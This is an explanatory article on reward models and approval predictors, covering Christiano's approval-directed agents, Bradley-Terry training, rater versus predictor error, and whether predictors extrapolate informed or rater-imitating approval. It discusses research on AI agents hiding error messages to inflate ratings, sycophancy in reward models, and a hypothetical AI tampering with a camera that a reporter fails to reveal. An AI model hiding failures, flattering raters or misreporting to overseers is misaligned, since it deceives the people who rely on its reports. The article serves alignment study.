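# What a learned approval predictor outputs on actions its human raters could not judge

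## The approval predictor and the limits of its training data

An approval predictor is a model trained on human ratings of actions to predict ratings for actions that nobody has rated. An action can be almost any output of an AI system, such as an answer to a question, a move in a game, or a change to a program. AI developers routinely build such models, usually called reward models, to train chatbots and coding agents. People rate a modest number of outputs, and the reward model trained on those ratings then scores the many more outputs used to train the system. The person whose approval the system should serve is called the principal. The ratings come from a rater, who may be the principal or a hired stand-in.

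A new action poses no special difficulty if it resembles the rated ones and the rater could have assessed it just as easily. If the rater would have missed the action's faults, the predictor still outputs a number, but it is not obvious whose opinion that number represents.

### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed building safe AI around predicted approval. His *Approval directed agents* imagines an AI agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each action "if he considered it at length" and takes the action with the highest estimate. A goal-directed agent instead takes the action that best brings about some outcome. In chess, a goal-directed program would play the move most likely to win, while Arthur would play the move Hugh would think best, which may be a worse move.

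The simplest version of the loop needs a system that can assign probabilities to sentences in ordinary language. For each available action, Arthur uses the system to predict how Hugh would rate it on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to consider it. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating, and the loop repeats in the new situation. Hugh does nothing himself, since his rating is hypothetical. For Christiano, this is much of the appeal, because Hugh can oversee many Arthurs at once and can hypothetically consider each decision for far longer than a real person could.

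Without such a system, Arthur has to learn from examples what Hugh approves of. It keeps a probabilistic model of two series, its own observations and Hugh's approvals. At each step it takes the action with the highest predicted approval, then records what it observes next. Hugh may rate any action at any time, or none at all, and Arthur updates the model whenever he enters a rating. Arthur therefore maximizes a forecast of what Hugh will say, "if Hugh says anything at all", and most actions never receive a real rating. A later version of Christiano's proposal makes ratings explicitly rare. The system normally just takes its chosen action, but with small probability it sends a description of the action to a human operator, who scores it between −1 and 1.

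Christiano was less comfortable with learning from examples than with the plain-language version, and would not have used it where the stakes were high. But learning from examples is closer to what developers build. A current language model can take Christiano's question as a prompt, but its answer still depends on what it learned in training, and a good part of that came from ratings by people who did not deliberate at length.

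Hugh cannot do all the rating himself. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, points out that even one person in ordinary life entertains millions of plans a year, and that AI systems doing useful amounts of work would need billions or trillions of evaluations. A learned substitute therefore has to do the rating for Hugh. Byrnes asks what happens when the substitute "comes apart from the ground truth", and leaves the question open.

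### From comparisons to a score

Today's approval predictors are usually trained on comparisons. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the method, Nathan Lambert gives an example with two answers to a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other vaguely mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator, usually a person and sometimes another AI, marks the better answer, and many such comparisons make up the training set.

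To turn marks into scores, developers assume a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the request, *r* is the score that the reward model outputs, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean an even chance. If A scores two points higher, it has an 88% chance of winning the comparison. Lambert calls this formula a useful approximation and not a law of nature. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still lists it as the basis of the most common training objective for reward models.

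Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible by lowering the loss −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) for each pair. The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so training adjusts the model more in the second case. In practice the model is a language model with a small layer added at the end that outputs a single number.

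The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same request. Adding 100 to all of those scores changes no predicted preference, so a score of 7 cannot be interpreted on its own.

The size of the difference between two predicted scores reflects how reliably raters prefer one answer to the other, not how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has the higher expected rating, so Arthur drives. For the expected ratings to favor the sensible choice, Hugh has to give a very bad rating to driving onto a failing bridge and only a small penalty to needless caution. A bare comparison can't record that difference, because an annotator who prefers the cautious option gives the same label whether the other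 option wastes a minute or kills someone. Some developers do train on the strength of a preference. Lambert reports that Meta added a margin for strongly preferred answers when it trained Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 of the pairs came from two published datasets of annotated comparisons. For most of the rest, the developers gave a stronger model a slightly off-topic version of a request and paired its answer, labeled as the worse one, with a weaker model's answer to the real request. The reward model then scored eight responses to each of 128 prompts at every training step. Over around 800 steps, it scored roughly 820,000 responses that no person had rated.

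### An action that the rater cannot judge

Suppose Hugh's company keeps its customer records in a fifteen-year-old program, and Arthur, a coding agent, proposes a change to how the program stores dates. Hugh has ten minutes to review about sixty lines of code and the results of the tests that the company runs on every change. The code reads well and the tests all pass, and Hugh approves the change. But the tests contain only recent records. When the changed program opens a record from the early years, it misreads the old date format and saves a wrong date over the right one, with no error message.

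An action is *judgeable* if the rater can assess its merits from what they see in the time they have, and *unjudgeable* otherwise. Whether an action is judgeable depends as much on the rater and what they see as on the action itself. Hugh, for example, could judge the change in a minute if he were shown one old record before and after it. Ordinary actions can be unjudgeable too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an AI-written legal contract of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. If a second AI system flags a few suspect lines, a person can quickly judge whether those lines contain a flaw.

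The software change has three approval scores. *Reported approval* is the rating the rater would give based on what they can see. *Informed approval* is the rating the same person would give if they understood the action and its consequences. *Predicted approval* is the predictor's output. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, Hugh's reported approval is 8 and his informed approval is 1.

### Which informed Hugh?

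One can observe reported approval by asking people for it, but informed approval is hypothetical, and those who write about it imagine several different situations.

In Christiano's plain-language question, Hugh understands the situation and has a few hours. That might be enough to judge the software change if he uses the time to restore an old backup and test the new code on it. Rereading the sixty lines may make him more confident without helping him judge the change.

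*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets a higher goal of feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons behind the AI system's output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. Such feedback catches the corrupted dates if Arthur noticed the old format and went ahead anyway. If Arthur never came across an old record, its reasons contain no hint of the problem. Hugh could understand them all and still give the change an 8, unless reflection alone led him to wonder about the early years. Elsewhere, Christiano lets the hypothetical Hugh judge with hindsight, and that Hugh gives the change a 1 regardless of what Arthur knew.

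A third approach is to give Hugh help, but the answer then depends on the helper. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones will often leave some on which human experts disagree. One database engineer might tell Hugh that wrong dates on long-closed accounts hardly matter, while another might call any silent corruption disqualifying. If the helper is an AI, the form of the help matters too. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues studied people checking the factual accuracy of AI outputs with an AI assistant. Assistance improved their accuracy, but they relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. "What Hugh would say with AI assistance" therefore refers to several possible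 ratings, some of them closer to the assistant's opinion than to Hugh's.

Giving Hugh more time to think may not solve the problem either. Christiano worries that a person who reflected for a very long time might end up with different priorities, perhaps caring less about the real world or believing they were in a simulation. He prefers a few hours of thought at a desk under normal conditions because this stays close to ordinary life. That is sensible, but it gives up some of the understanding Hugh could gain from longer reflection in order to keep his priorities recognizably his own.

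In the software example, most of these versions of informed approval agree once Hugh learns what happens to the old records, so we can treat his informed approval as the rating he would give if he knew that fact. When the versions differ, the claim that a predictor outputs informed approval is incomplete until someone specifies which version they mean.

### Two errors in one number

The gap between what the predictor outputs and what an informed Hugh would say splits into two parts:

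$$\text{predicted} - \text{informed} = \underbrace{(\text{predicted} - \text{reported})}_{\text{predictor error}} + \underbrace{(\text{reported} - \text{informed})}_{\text{rater error}}$$

This identity holds for any numbers, and it is useful because the two parts have different causes. Predictor error comes from failing to forecast the rater, while rater error is the rater's own mistake and exists even if no one trains a model. For the software change, the rater error is 8 − 1 = +7. Four possible predictors, with invented outputs, compare as follows.

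| Predicted approval | Predictor error | Rater error | Predicted minus informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | +7 | +7 |
| 1 | −7 | +7 | 0 |
| 5 | −3 | +7 | +4 |
| 9.5 | +1.5 | +7 | +8.5 |

The predictor that outputs 8 predicts Hugh's rating exactly but is badly wrong about the change. Hugh would want the predictor that outputs 1 if he understood the situation, yet testing it against his actual rating would show an error of seven points. More ratings of the same kind push predictor error towards zero but don't reduce rater error, so for an action like this one they can move a correct prediction away from the truth.

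A reward model's scores have no fixed zero, so the split applies to the gap between two actions. Suppose a duller change leaves old records alone, and Hugh rates it 6 whether or not he is informed. The corrupting change scores 2 higher than this one by reported approval but 5 lower by informed approval. The rater error in the gap is again 7, which is enough to reverse the choice.

The split also treats the rater and the principal as one person. A hired rater who fully understands an action may still want something different from what the principal wants, and that difference would add another term to the split.

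### Why the predictor scores it anyway

Christiano acknowledged that the design limits the quality of Arthur's decisions to the lesser of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both. If Arthur sees a brilliant chess sacrifice that Hugh would call a blunder, Arthur does not play it. Byrnes makes the same point with an AI system that is inventing future nanotechnology and considers a plan in terms its supervisor has never heard of. An imitation of the supervisor cannot usefully evaluate such a plan.

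Christiano's answer was to strengthen the hypothetical Hugh with computers, assistants, long stretches of time and hindsight, and to let Arthur help build better overseers step by step. This raises the cap only if the predictor's output follows the strengthened Hugh, but the ratings in its training data come from the ordinary one. If the output follows the ordinary Hugh, the cap depends on what he can judge with ten minutes and sixty lines of code, and Arthur's knowledge of the old date format goes unused. Arthur may also fall short of the cap. Christiano grants that Hugh may rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and an agent that looks for high ratings may find those actions.

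The standard design gives the predictor no way to decline to score an action its raters could not judge. The formula treats each answer's appeal as independent of the answers it is compared with. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) identifies this assumption as what allows a model trained on pairs to score a single candidate. The resulting model assigns a number to any input and has no separate output for "the raters could not have told", and training requires a number for every candidate.

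Annotators often have no way to record that they couldn't judge a response. In one of the datasets behind *Nemotron-Cascade*, they rate each pair of responses from −3 to 3 according to which is better and by how much. Zero means that the two are similar, not that the annotator couldn't tell, and the developers discarded the pairs rated zero.

Rubrics, an increasingly common alternative, make the judgement more explicit. A rubric lists criteria, a judge decides whether the response meets each one, and a weighted sum of the decisions gives the score. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a comparison instead combines every criterion into one verdict, which hides which parts of a response are wrong. "Leaves existing records intact" would be a good criterion for the software change, but a person or model still has to determine whether the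 change meets it, and a judge who sees only the sixty lines and the passing tests has the same information Hugh had.

Developers sometimes keep a reward model away from inputs it handles badly. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that prompts unlike those in the preference data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, because the scores were inaccurate or misleading, so the team drew prompts from the preference data itself. The team also left out mathematics and competitive programming, where automatic checkers give a more reliable signal. In an early experiment, including the mathematics prompts had lowered the score on a competition test by 2%. These precautions only filter prompts, though, and the software change could easily be a response to a familiar prompt. An automatic checker doesn't help either, because the checker here was the company's tests, which the change passed.

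## What a rating records when the rater cannot judge the action

Hugh never rated the software change itself. He looked at sixty lines of code and some test results, formed a view of what the change would probably do, and rated that. Write *O(a)* for what the rater sees of an action *a*. Several different things could be true of an action that looks like this, and the rater gives each possibility *s* some probability *B*(*s* | *O(a)*). If *G(s)* is the rating they would give if they knew that *s* was true, then

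$$\text{reported}(a)=\sum_s B\big(s \mid O(a)\big)\,G(s), \qquad \text{informed}(a)=G(s_a)$$

where *s*ₐ is what is actually true of the action. Say Hugh would give 9 to a change that handles the old records properly and 1 to a change that corrupts them. His rating of 8 then means that he puts the chance of corruption at one in eight, since 7/8 × 9 + 1/8 × 1 = 8.

Two changes that look the same to Hugh get the same rating. A safe change in the same tidy style would also get an 8, although his informed approval of it is 9. His rater error is therefore +7 on the corrupting change and −1 on the safe one. If exactly one in eight such changes corrupts records, these errors cancel and Hugh is right on average. But they cancel only for the mix of changes he has in mind. If more than one in eight of Arthur's tidy changes start to corrupt records, Hugh still gives each one an 8, and his ratings become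 too high on average.

The formula applies most clearly when the rater is missing information. It also covers a rater who can see everything on the screen but can't follow it, as long as *O(a)* means what the rater takes in.

### Hidden failures and needless proof

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes training an AI system on ratings of this kind. In its model, the rater compares two courses of action and chooses between them by the Bradley–Terry formula, based on how valuable each seems from what the rater saw. The training method assumes that the rater saw everything. If comparisons are unlimited and what happened fully determines what the rater sees, the learned score equals reported approval up to a constant, so an AI system trained to maximize that score does whatever looks best to the rater.

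Lang and colleagues split the rater's error by its sign. The *overestimation error* of an outcome is the amount by which reported approval exceeds informed approval, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which reported approval falls short of informed approval, or zero if it doesn't. Each error can be averaged over everything an AI system does and compared with the average for a reference way of behaving, here the truly best one.

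- *Deceptive inflation* means that the system's average overestimation error is higher than the reference's, and so is its average reported approval.
- *Overjustification* means that its average underestimation error is lower than the reference's, and so is the true value of what it does.

Neither definition mentions intention. Lang and colleagues prove that if the behavior with the highest reported approval is not truly the best, and the truly best behavior does not have the highest reported approval, then at least one of the two failures must occur. The proof uses the fact that average reported approval minus average true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Moving from the truly best behavior to the one with the highest reported approval raises reported approval and lowers true value. The difference between them therefore grows, which is possible only if overestimation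 rises or underestimation falls.

In one of their small examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log. The drivers are worth 1, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. The rater dislikes concealment and would subtract another 1 if they knew about it. A logged failure is worth −4 in total and a hidden one −5.

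Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, and that a rater who sees a log with no mention of CUDA thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure. The rater values this silent log at ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2. Hiding a failure lowers its true value by 1 but raises the rater's estimate of it by 2. The table gives the averages for this case and a second one, in which CUDA installs a tenth of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

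| Plan | True value, even odds | Rated value, even odds | True value, long odds | Rated value, long odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation is as likely to succeed as to fail, hiding errors has the highest rated value, although logging them is better. This is deceptive inflation, and it persists unless the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 5/6 likely. When the installation is unlikely to succeed, the agent should stop after the drivers, but a suspicious rater takes the silent log as a sign of a cover-up. The highest-rated plan is then to attempt the installation anyway, with full logging, to show that nothing is hidden, which is overjustification. When Lang and colleagues fitted rewards to a simulated rater's choices, the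 resulting agents chose these same plans.

One possible repair is to tell the learning method what the rater couldn't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four test cases by giving the method the rater's exact beliefs. The agent then chose the truly best plan in three of them, but it still hid errors in the even-odds case. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the method can't learn from any number of ratings how the rater would value the two outcomes separately. The repair also needs a correct account of what each rater believes, which is hard to get outside a toy example.

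### Random and systematic error

Some rater error does little harm because it averages out. If a reviewer understands every change perfectly but is careless, and their ratings land 3 points too high or too low at random, a single rating is off by 3, but the average of a hundred ratings of the same change is typically off by about 0.3. A predictor gets much the same benefit without repeat ratings, because it pools ratings of similar actions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a version of this for comparisons. If the noise is independent across options and has the same distribution for each, pairwise training puts the options in the right order, under mild conditions and with enough data.

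Hugh's error on the corrupted dates is different because it recurs. He overrates a change whenever it mishandles old records and the tests contain only recent ones, and most reviewers would do the same. Collecting more ratings of such changes repeats the mistake. If these mistakes correlate with something the predictor can detect in its input, it can learn them as it learns anything else reviewers like, and more data makes it better at reproducing them.

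### Measured biases

The best-documented systematic error is a preference for agreement. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features of human preference. Several recent papers, including that one, start from this result.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on ratings directly. In one study, 804 people read an account of a personal dispute in which the consensus of human judges had put the narrator in the wrong. Participants took the narrator's point of view and read an AI answer that either affirmed the narrator's behavior or sided with the consensus. The affirming answers got quality ratings about 9% higher. In a second study, another 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict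 of their own with a chatbot, and the affirming chatbot was again rated about 9% higher. In both studies, the affirming answers also left people more convinced that they were in the right. So the answers had changed the beliefs that people then used to judge them, which the formula above doesn't account for.

Hired raters with no stake may be less susceptible to flattery. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed paid raters pairs of answers to opinionated questions, with one answer in each pair rewritten to flatter the person asking. The raters chose the flattering version only about half the time, while chatbots acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. The flattery was heavy, and subtler praise might have swayed people more. Still, the contrast fits a conjecture by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*,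 that ratings favor agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. One reason is that a rater who shares the mistake in the prompt will take the correction for an error. If the conjecture is right, having the principal do the rating removes one source of error but strengthens the bias toward agreement.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models prefer answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests or insists on something false, generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score, even though a rater could have looked up the correct answers. Their theory implies that larger datasets won't remove the problem. If raters choose by the Bradley–Terry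 formula, the learned reward favors agreement even with unlimited comparisons whenever the raters' log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer, averaged over pairs, are above zero.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people's and models' judgments of the same answers, testing five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite it back. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, and they differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair. The models were four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, and three chatbots used as judges.

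The reward models scored the list-formatted version higher 89.5% of the time and the wordier one higher 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their rankings differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. On formatting the rankings mostly matched, because people liked lists too. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, annotators had picked the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had structure, and the jargon-heavy answer in 54.4% of the pairs that differed in jargon. The preferences in the training data were often slight, but on the rewritten pairs the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

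Much of this error comes from the predictor rather than the raters. The raters mildly disliked padding and vagueness, but the models rewarded them. One plausible reason is that jargon in ordinary training data often comes with real expertise, so a model can learn to treat it as a sign of expertise, while a person who sees it in isolation notices that it adds nothing. The raters in the experiment were also not the people who annotated the training data, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

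*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also finds only a small lean in human preference data, with a consistent but modest tilt towards longer answers and a slight one towards positive tone. Preferring the longer answer is sometimes right, since some questions need one. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites tests of two methods for removing length bias. Both methods lowered the reward models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer for good reason.

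There is less evidence on confident tone. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists overconfidence among the known biases of reward models, and *BiasReducer* (2026) tests whether reward models unduly favor assertiveness and appeals to authority. A preference for jargon is probably the most similar bias that has been measured in both people and models, and the models were more biased than the people.

A high rate of agreement with human labels doesn't rule any of this out. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 language models to compare answers and list their reasons, then checked the reasons against those of human experts. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. One prompt asked for advertisements under a limit of 100, which the experts took to mean 100 characters. The experts preferred the answer that kept to the limit and named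 the product, and so did OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini. o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons. o3-mini gave none, and praised the answer's emojis and its "Under 100 Characters" heading without checking the length. Training on preference labels alone would have rewarded both models equally on this pair.

### Experts and laypeople in one pool

Raters also differ. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied annotators who checked an AI system's suggestions on a task with objectively right answers. Their attitudes towards AI affected how they responded to the suggestions, and bonuses for the top performers made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Datasets seldom record raters' attitudes or incentives. *BA-DPO* (2026) notes that standard training treats all annotators as if they shared a single underlying reward.

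Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the predictor's input, such as a rater's expertise. They prove that with unlimited data, and with every pair of options equally likely to come up, pairwise training ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another. This happens because training adjusts the scores until each option's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, and in the Bradley–Terry formula a higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate.

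Raters might compare three versions of Hugh's software change. One is tidy but corrupts old dates, one is dull and safe, and one plainly fails the company's tests. Laypeople see only the code and test results. Experts notice the date problem, and they prefer even the failing version to the tidy one because the failing version would never reach customers. Each rater always picks the version they would rate higher.

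| Version | Layperson's rating | Expert's rating | Mean rating, 70% laypeople | Borda count, 70% laypeople | Borda count, 60% laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy, corrupts old dates | 8 | 1 | 5.9 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Dull, safe | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Fails the tests | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

When 70% of the raters are laypeople, the predictor ranks the corrupting version first. Averaging the ratings would have put the safe version narrowly ahead, because experts rate it five points higher than the corrupting version and laypeople rate it only two points lower. Comparisons don't record the size of these differences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average ratings from comparisons alone.

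When 60% of the raters are laypeople, the predictor now ranks the safe version first, the corrupting version second and the failing version last. Most raters still prefer the corrupting version to the safe one. But the safe version ranks higher because no rater prefers the failing version to it, while experts prefer the failing version to the corrupting one. No rater in the pool would give this ranking, since laypeople would put the corrupting version first and experts would put it last.

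Pooling can also push scores down for actions that raters find hard to judge. In a synthetic experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues spread options evenly between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its position on the scale. For options above 0.8, half the ratings were twice the true value and half were zero, so the average was still correct. The trained scores followed Borda count, which ranks options by how often they win comparisons. An option worth 0.9 on average wins 50% of its comparisons, while one that everyone values at 0.5 wins 60%. A mixed pool may therefore undervalue a good action because its members disagree about it.

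The same thing happens with real data when the hidden context is which question the raters were asked. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts. A model trained on the harmlessness comparisons did so for 3.7%, and one trained on both did so for 25.1%.

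They propose a predictor that outputs a range of possible scores for each response, which is wide when the raters disagree. Judging responses by the bottom of the range cut the jailbreak figure for one such model from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This works when some raters see the problem. If none of them notices the corrupted dates, they all agree, the range is narrow, and the corrupting change still scores well.

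Recording who gave each rating would help more, at least in principle. *BA-DPO* mentions earlier work that used annotators' identities to estimate how reliable each one is, but a method that treats agreement with the others as a sign of reliability would rate a lone expert as unreliable. The predictor must also use the context it receives. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that made clear what kind of answer the user wanted, such as a technical explanation or one for laypeople, with four candidate answers for each prompt. The best model ranked the right answer first 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

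### A perfect fit to the ratings

Suppose Hugh provides unlimited ratings, nobody else provides any, and the model is flexible enough to fit them exactly. If his ratings act as Bradley–Terry scores, he picks the corrupting change over the dull one 88% of the time. A model that reproduces this has an average loss of 0.37 on the pair. No model can have a lower loss, because Hugh does not always make the same choice. A model that output his informed approval would give the corrupting change less than a 1% chance of winning, and its average loss would be 4.4, about twelve times as high. A model that fits Hugh's ratings perfectly therefore reproduces the approval he reports, including his mistakes.

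## Why the training ratings do not settle how the predictor extrapolates

Hugh's company could try to keep his mistakes out of the predictor by training it only on actions he can judge. Suppose it shows him an old customer record before and after each change, and keeps only the ratings he gives with that record in front of him. Those ratings are right. But the predictor also has to score thousands of changes that Arthur will later propose and nobody will review. For many of them, Hugh would have seen only the code and the usual tests if he had reviewed them.

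*Informed extrapolation* means that the predictor outputs informed approval on unjudgeable actions. *Rater-imitating extrapolation* means that it outputs reported approval on them, mistakes included. Assume that the predictor's input contains enough of the company's code to work out what happens to old records. With Hugh's ratings as before, the two rules give these scores:

| Change | What Hugh would see | In the training data? | Informed rule | Imitating rule |
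|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | An old record, intact | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| Corrupting | An old record, damaged | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | Sixty lines and passing tests | No | 9 | 8 |
| Corrupting | Sixty lines and passing tests | No | 1 | 8 |

Both rules fit the training ratings perfectly, and a million more ratings of the same kind would not distinguish between them. Testing on held-out ratings would not help either, because those also concern changes that Hugh could judge.

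Bayes' rule makes the point precisely. Write *I* for the informed rule, *R* for the imitating rule, and *D* for the ratings *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. If the ratings are independent once the rule is fixed, then

$$\log\frac{P(I\mid D)}{P(R\mid D)}=\log\frac{P(I)}{P(R)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(y_i\mid a_i,I)}{P(y_i\mid a_i,R)}$$

The left side is the log odds between the two rules after training, where zero means even odds. Each term in the sum compares how well the rules predict one rating. For an action the raters could judge, the rules predict nearly the same rating, so the term is about zero. Training therefore leaves the odds roughly unchanged.

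A neural network doesn't carry out this calculation, but the prior odds represent its *inductive bias*, which is whatever leads a learning method to one rule rather than another that fits the training data equally well. The bias depends on the network's design, the training procedure and what the model learned before it saw any ratings, and nobody can write it down for a large model. Theorists often use the length of a rule's description in its place. Each extra bit halves the rule's prior probability, so a rule that is twenty bits shorter starts out about a million times as likely. Much of the debate about extrapolation is about which rule is shorter.

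### The naive training strategy

*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* poses the problem for AI systems that answer questions. In what Christiano calls the naive training strategy, a system is trained both to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. People supply the training answers, but only for questions they can answer reliably. Suppose the system buys a stock because it has inferred that two companies' executives are in extensive talks and expects a merger. Christiano wants it to report the talks and the expected merger when asked, even if no person could have answered unaided.

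The *intended policy* is to answer honestly and as well as the system can. The *instrumental policy* is to give whatever answers earn a low loss in training. Usually that means predicting what a person would answer, but if the developers switch to another loss function, it means giving whatever answers score well on that one. Both policies do well on the training questions, but they give different answers where people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. An approval predictor is a special case, a system that is only asked how good an action is.

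Christiano had long avoided the naive strategy because he feared it would produce the instrumental policy. But after seven years of talking with machine learning researchers, he had the impression that many of the optimists were counting on smart enough models to generalize in the intended way, so he thought it was worth looking for the simplest case in which they wouldn't.

### The diamond and the camera

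*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) works through such a case. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. A forecasting model takes the camera footage so far and a plan for operating the machinery, and predicts the footage that will follow. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose footage looks good to them. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their footage still looks fine. But a model that correctly predicts the footage from a tampered camera must somehow represent the tampering in its internal computation. The problem of getting a model to report such information is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

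The obvious attempt is to add a second output, the *reporter*, which has access to the forecasting model's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train it on cases in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can easily spot any tampering. Two quite different reporters would do equally well:

- The *direct translator* finds where the forecasting model represents the diamond's location and puts that into human terms.
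- The *human simulator* takes the plan and the expected footage and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers on the training cases, so their loss is identical too. If the system later tampers with the camera in a way that people can't detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. The first is informed extrapolation and the second is rater-imitating extrapolation, in another setting. The distinction is still used, for example in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to favor the direct translator.

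Better data can rule out the simplest form of the human simulator. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the case, since the operator knows what happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred ways to hack the camera. The operator uses number 9, while an observer thinks to check only for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong.

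Christiano and his co-authors answer with an improved counterexample, a reporter that uses everything people know to draw the best conclusions it can from the plan and the footage, rather than copying human inference. In effect, it checks for all one hundred hacks, so it does as well as the direct translator on any case a human operator can devise. But if the AI system exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows, this reporter still reports that the diamond is safe.

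In the software example, a predictor could similarly keep Hugh's values and his view of the sixty lines but replace his one-in-eight guess with a better estimate. If half of Arthur's tidy changes corrupt records, it would give each a 5, since ½ × 9 + ½ × 1 = 5. That score is right on average, while Hugh's 8 is too high. But the corrupting change and the safe one still get the same score, so outperforming the rater does not show that a predictor outputs informed approval.

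Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. It covers training methods that do not distinguish between systems that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such a method may produce a system that outputs the evaluator's verdicts, including the wrong ones. In one of their examples, a model learns from an engineer's labels whether code is correct. Every training label is right, but the engineer would miss subtle faults in other code.

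The theorem gives no probability for that outcome. It assumes indifference, but a real training method has an inductive bias that might favor either rule. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the difficulty of translating between different concepts.

### Which rule is simpler?

One argument for informed extrapolation is that it involves fewer steps. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* considers a system trained on correct answers to questions that people can answer. "Figure out the answer" seems simpler to learn than "figure out what a person would answer". The second instruction is short, but following it requires modeling all the reasoning the person would use. The same argument applies to ratings. To compute Hugh's informed approval, a predictor has to predict what a change does and how much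 he would like that. To compute his reported approval, it also has to predict what he sees and what he concludes from it.

The same post warns that a simple objective isn't enough. A reporter trained only on human-level questions may learn to reason for itself at about that level, and then it can't answer harder questions, whatever its objective. To answer those, it has to use the forecasting model's information, and the rule for extracting that information may be complicated.

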